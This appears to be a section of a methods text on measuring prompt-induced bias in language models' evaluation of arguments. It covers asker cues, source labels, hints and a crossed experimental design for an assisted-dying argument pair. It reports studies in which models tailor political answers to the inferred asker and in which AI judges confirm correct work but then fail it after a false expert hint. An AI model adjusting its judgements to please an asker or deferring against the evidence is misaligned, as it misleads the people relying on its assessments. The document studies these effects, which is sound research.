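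A model that can pick the stronger argument may fail when asked to pick the weaker one. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 correctly identified the winner of a debate 82% of the time but the loser only 38% of the time. If it had always named the side it thought had won, it would have scored 18% on the second question, so it apparently did this in many debates but not all. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. Newer models may not make this mistake, but it is easy to check by asking which argument is stronger and, separately, which is weaker. The model should name a different argument each time.

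Some questions favour one side even when the experimenter asks them about both arguments. If the current law bans assisted dying, the question "Is this argument strong enough to justify changing the law?" holds the permissive argument to a high standard and makes little sense for the restrictive one. A lower score for the permissive argument might only reflect caution about changing laws. The question "How well does the conclusion follow from the evidence described?" doesn't have this problem.

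*More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that wording a question with "more" or "less" pushes models' answers in a predictable direction, even in simple number comparisons with a known right answer. Asking whether patients were "more afraid" after one change in the law and "less afraid" after the other could therefore create an asymmetry between the two prompts. Both prompts could instead ask, "How did patients' fear change?"

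Experimenters can also ask each question in several forms and check whether the answers agree. *FramingQA* (2026) uses questions that name either the correct answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms. Its strictest score gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly. For the assisted-dying pair, the experimenter could ask whether the comparison group is suitable and, in a separate conversation, whether it is unsuitable. If the model says yes both times, it is agreeing with the question instead of judging the study.

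### Who seems to be asking

A prompt that contains no opinion can still influence a model, because the model may infer who wrote it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from three political questionnaires. They varied only a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The main experiment collected 30,990 answers.

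Without that sentence, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The table covers the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differed most, and gives the share on which a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

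The conservative cue lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, while the progressive cue raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the models' answers were from those of each party's supporters. On that scale the rightward shift averaged eight times the leftward one, so the size of the imbalance depends on the measure. The models also had less room to move left, since a share of 70% to 77% can rise by at most 30 points.

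Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models adjust their answers to the asker rather than express a fixed ideology, and that this affects ordinary audits too, because even a questionnaire that doesn't describe the asker suggests a certain kind of asker. In a follow-up, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no asker described, the models chose the answer favoured by Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic.

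They also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80). They would expect a model with a firm ideology to resist such a shift. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and those that started further left had more room to move right. The correlation would have been just as strong if every model had treated the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative and ended up in about the same place.

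The experiment shows convincingly that the answers depend on who is asking, but less clearly how much of the usual left lean is accommodation. When the asker was an "ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey, the answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they have no neutral prompt and that the lean might remain with one.

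In a matched-pair experiment, the model's prior stance is less certain because its answer may depend on who it assumes is asking. A model that says the permissive law is better may have assumed the asker is an academic and given the answer an academic would like. The experimenter can test whether the stance holds by asking for it with no asker described, with a supporter of the permissive law asking, and with an opponent asking.

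The same three askers can then request ratings of the arguments. Suppose that, after the reference readers' gap is subtracted, a model rates the permissive argument 1.8 points too high for a supporter and 0.2 points too high for an opponent. The midpoint, 1.0, estimates the bias that is present whoever asks, and half the difference, 0.8, estimates how far the model shifts its ratings towards the asker's view. This calculation assumes that the shift is the same size in both directions, which the political questionnaires give some reason to doubt, so the result with no asker described is also worth reporting.

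### Who wrote the argument

Labels on the texts can change a model's verdict without appearing in its explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The models chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers added a sentence about each text's author or date, then swapped the two sentences without moving the texts.

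GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Since the texts and their order were the same, the 30-point difference must come from the dates. Attributing an answer to a human expert rather than an unknown source raised its selection rate by 18 points. Smaller differences, such as the 4 points between human and machine authorship, could easily be chance, since 4 points is a net change of four verdicts in a hundred.

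The labels never appeared in the models' stated reasons, which were clarity, fluency and completeness. An experimenter therefore can't rule out a label's influence by reading the critiques. In the assisted-dying pair, both studies should have the same date and no named author.

The effect of a named source can depend on what it is arguing for, so giving both arguments the same source can still bias the comparison. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes 26 audit conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated a policy argument from 0 to 1, then rated the same text under the names of different politicians and organisations. In one conversation, an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt scored 0.65 under Christian Lindner, who was known for fiscal restraint. It scored 0.60 under the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, and the model wrote that the position didn't fit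 her party. In another, an argument for relaxing the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under Lindner, because he seemed to be arguing against his usual view.

Loi acknowledges the limits of this audit. The attributions came one after another in a single conversation, so the ratings were not independent, and each might reflect a contrast with the one before. The model that ran the conversations also judged them. In eight conversations, the ratings didn't change. Loi treats the audit as a source of a hypothesis, not as a measurement of an effect.

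He tested the hypothesis in a preregistered study that made a separate request for each rating. The clearest result involved GPT-6 Sol and two American political groups, one anti-war and one conservative.

| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the source depended on the argument, perhaps because the national-security case was unexpected from an anti-war group. The gap between the two groups was 0.28 for one argument and 0.02 in the opposite direction for the other. A general preference for one group doesn't explain this, because it would produce the same gap for both arguments. Nor does a difference in argument quality, which would raise the better argument's score equally under both groups. But Loi had no ratings without a source, so he can't tell whether CODEPINK lowered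 the score or College Republicans raised it. Effects also varied between systems, and all of GPT-4o's were small.

Attributing both assisted-dying arguments to a hospice charity could also distort the comparison if the model expects the charity to favour the restrictive law. The experimenter should either leave out the source or test each argument with two sources, one expected to favour the restrictive law and one expected to oppose it.

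Loi accepts that models should sometimes consider sources. When a reader can't check a claim, it matters who is making it and what they have to gain, as it did for the Bayesian reader who judged an unfamiliar source by its report. He objects that a model's judgement of the source affects its score for the argument's strength. When the task is only to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence described, the author's identity is irrelevant.

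### Hints about the expected verdict

A prompt may also contain someone else's conclusion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied models that judge whether another AI system has completed a task and can check the evidence themselves, for example by running code or querying a database. In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt included a one-sentence false statement that an expert had found the work incomplete, the judge again confirmed the 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

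That case is an illustration, not an average. Across four judges and five collections of tasks, the false sentence overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict from three runs with the sentence and from three without it, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. A judge that is right 80% of the time on a given task would still reach the wrong majority verdict in about 10% of repetitions. The higher rates are therefore much better evidence of an effect than the lower ones, such as the roughly 10% of verdicts that changed when a reviewer admitted to having "only skimmed" the work.

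The hint's effect depended considerably on its wording and stated source. Asserting that a fault existed had much more effect than asking the judge to check for one. Hints that used "definitely" had more effect than those that used "might", as did hints attributed to a domain expert compared with those attributed to an earlier AI judge. On four of the five collections, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success.

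Another model compared the judges' reasoning with and without the hint. For the two Claude judges, it classified 67% and 75% of the harmful changes as cases in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

A matched-pair experiment can accidentally hint to the model that an argument is bad, even if the experimenter avoids obvious cues such as saying that an expert rejected it. If the experimenter's program passes the model a file called "flawed_restrictive_03", the name reveals that the argument is meant to be flawed. The instruction "Find the flaws" is also a mild hint. Although it is the same for both arguments, it might have a stronger effect when the model already rejects the conclusion.

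The model's own opinion can also act as a hint. In the moral dilemmas of *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models committed to a judgement far more often when the prompt presented it as "your" earlier judgement than when the same content appeared without that word. The effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones. This is another reason to present the arguments without reminding the model of its earlier stance.

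An experimenter who wants to study hints deliberately should keep the claim the same and change only the speaker. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer either to a verified expert or to a user who claims expertise. In the assisted-dying pair, the claim could be that the study is badly designed, and the speaker could be a palliative-care specialist or the person asking. This separates deference to experts from the tendency to agree with a user.

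### Asking the model to consider the opposite

Wording can reduce a bias as well as create one. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this on people in two experiments, one on how they judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, instructions to consider the opposite possibility corrected the bias more than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also corrected the bias.

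The instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted than the instruction to consider the opposite did. If participants had only been trying to please the experimenters, being told to be fair should have worked at least as well. More likely, most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, while considering the opposite gives them a specific check to carry out.

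For the assisted-dying pair, the instruction could be "Before you answer, consider how you would judge this study if patients' fear had changed in the other direction." This in effect asks the model to construct the other half of the matched pair. Results from people in 1984 don't establish that the instruction will work on language models, and two similar instructions have had poor results. Telling models to ignore plausibility did not stop belief bias in syllogisms, and Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude's answers more balanced but less helpful.

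The gap in ratings could shrink because the model has started to detect flaws in congenial arguments or because it has stopped reporting them in uncongenial ones, so a smaller gap alone would not show that the instruction had helped. Arguments with planted flaws, along with controls that have none, can distinguish these two cases. If the instruction works as intended, the hit rate for congenial arguments should rise without a matching rise in false alarms.

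### A crossed design for the assisted-dying pair

A crossed design combines every level of one factor with every level of the others, so the experimenter can separate their effects. For the assisted-dying pair, the factors are the conclusion (permissive or restrictive), the country (one that legalised assisted dying and one that banned it), the order of presentation and the wording. Three wordings are worth including: "evaluate this argument", "find the flaws", and "evaluate this argument" preceded by the instruction to consider the opposite. Every prompt should end with a request to rate how well the conclusion follows on a scale from 1 to 7, so the ratings are comparable.

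Order matters only when both arguments are in the same prompt, so the design has two parts.

| Arrangement | Factors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 2 conclusions × 2 countries × 3 wordings | 12 |
| Both arguments in one prompt | 2 orders × 2 countries × 2 wordings | 8 |

The second part leaves out the instruction to consider the opposite, because the opposite result is already in the prompt. That makes 20 conditions, or 40 if each argument has a flawed version and a clean control. In the joint prompts, either both arguments contain the flaw or neither does.

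Suppose the model favours the permissive law. The next table gives invented gaps between its ratings of the permissive and restrictive arguments. Each gap is an average over countries and presentation orders, minus the reference readers' gap.

| Wording | Separate conversations | Both in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Find the flaws | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consider the opposite, then evaluate | 0.4 | not used |

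An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. The interactions that matter most here are the ones that involve the conclusion:

- **Conclusion and wording.** The gap falls from 1.2 to 0.6 when the model has to look for flaws, so about half of the asymmetry depends on how the experimenter asks. It falls to 0.4 when the model first considers the opposite.
- **Conclusion and arrangement.** The gap falls from 1.2 to 0.3 when the model sees both arguments, so it mostly applies one standard when the comparison is in front of it.
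- **Conclusion and order.** Going first might raise the rating of the permissive argument by 0.8 points and that of the restrictive one by nothing.

Only ratings can reveal whether presentation order affects one argument more than the other. In a forced choice, order must affect both arguments equally. If P wins 70% of the time when first and 50% when second, its rival wins 50% when first and 30% when second, so the difference is 20 points for both. An interaction between order and wording, by contrast, doesn't favour either conclusion, and running both orders equally often is enough to control for it.

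Interactions are harder to detect than the average gap. If the gaps under two wordings vary independently, their difference has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting an interaction as large as the average gap takes four times as many topics. Using the same topics for every wording helps, because a topic on which the model is unusually biased tends to raise both gaps, and the increases partly cancel in the difference.

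With 40 conditions and five runs of each, one topic needs 200 conversations, and 40 topics need 8,000. Testing three kinds of asker in every condition would triple that. A smaller follow-up can vary the asker while using only separate conversations and the plain request to evaluate, which takes 2 conclusions × 2 countries × 3 askers = 12 conditions. Each wording should have a few paraphrases, spread across the runs, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

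The experimenter should choose one gap as the main result before collecting any data. Otherwise, they could look at all five gaps and report a bias of either 1.2 or 0.2 points for the same model. The gap from asking the model to evaluate the arguments in separate conversations is a sensible choice because this is closest to how people use models to assess arguments.
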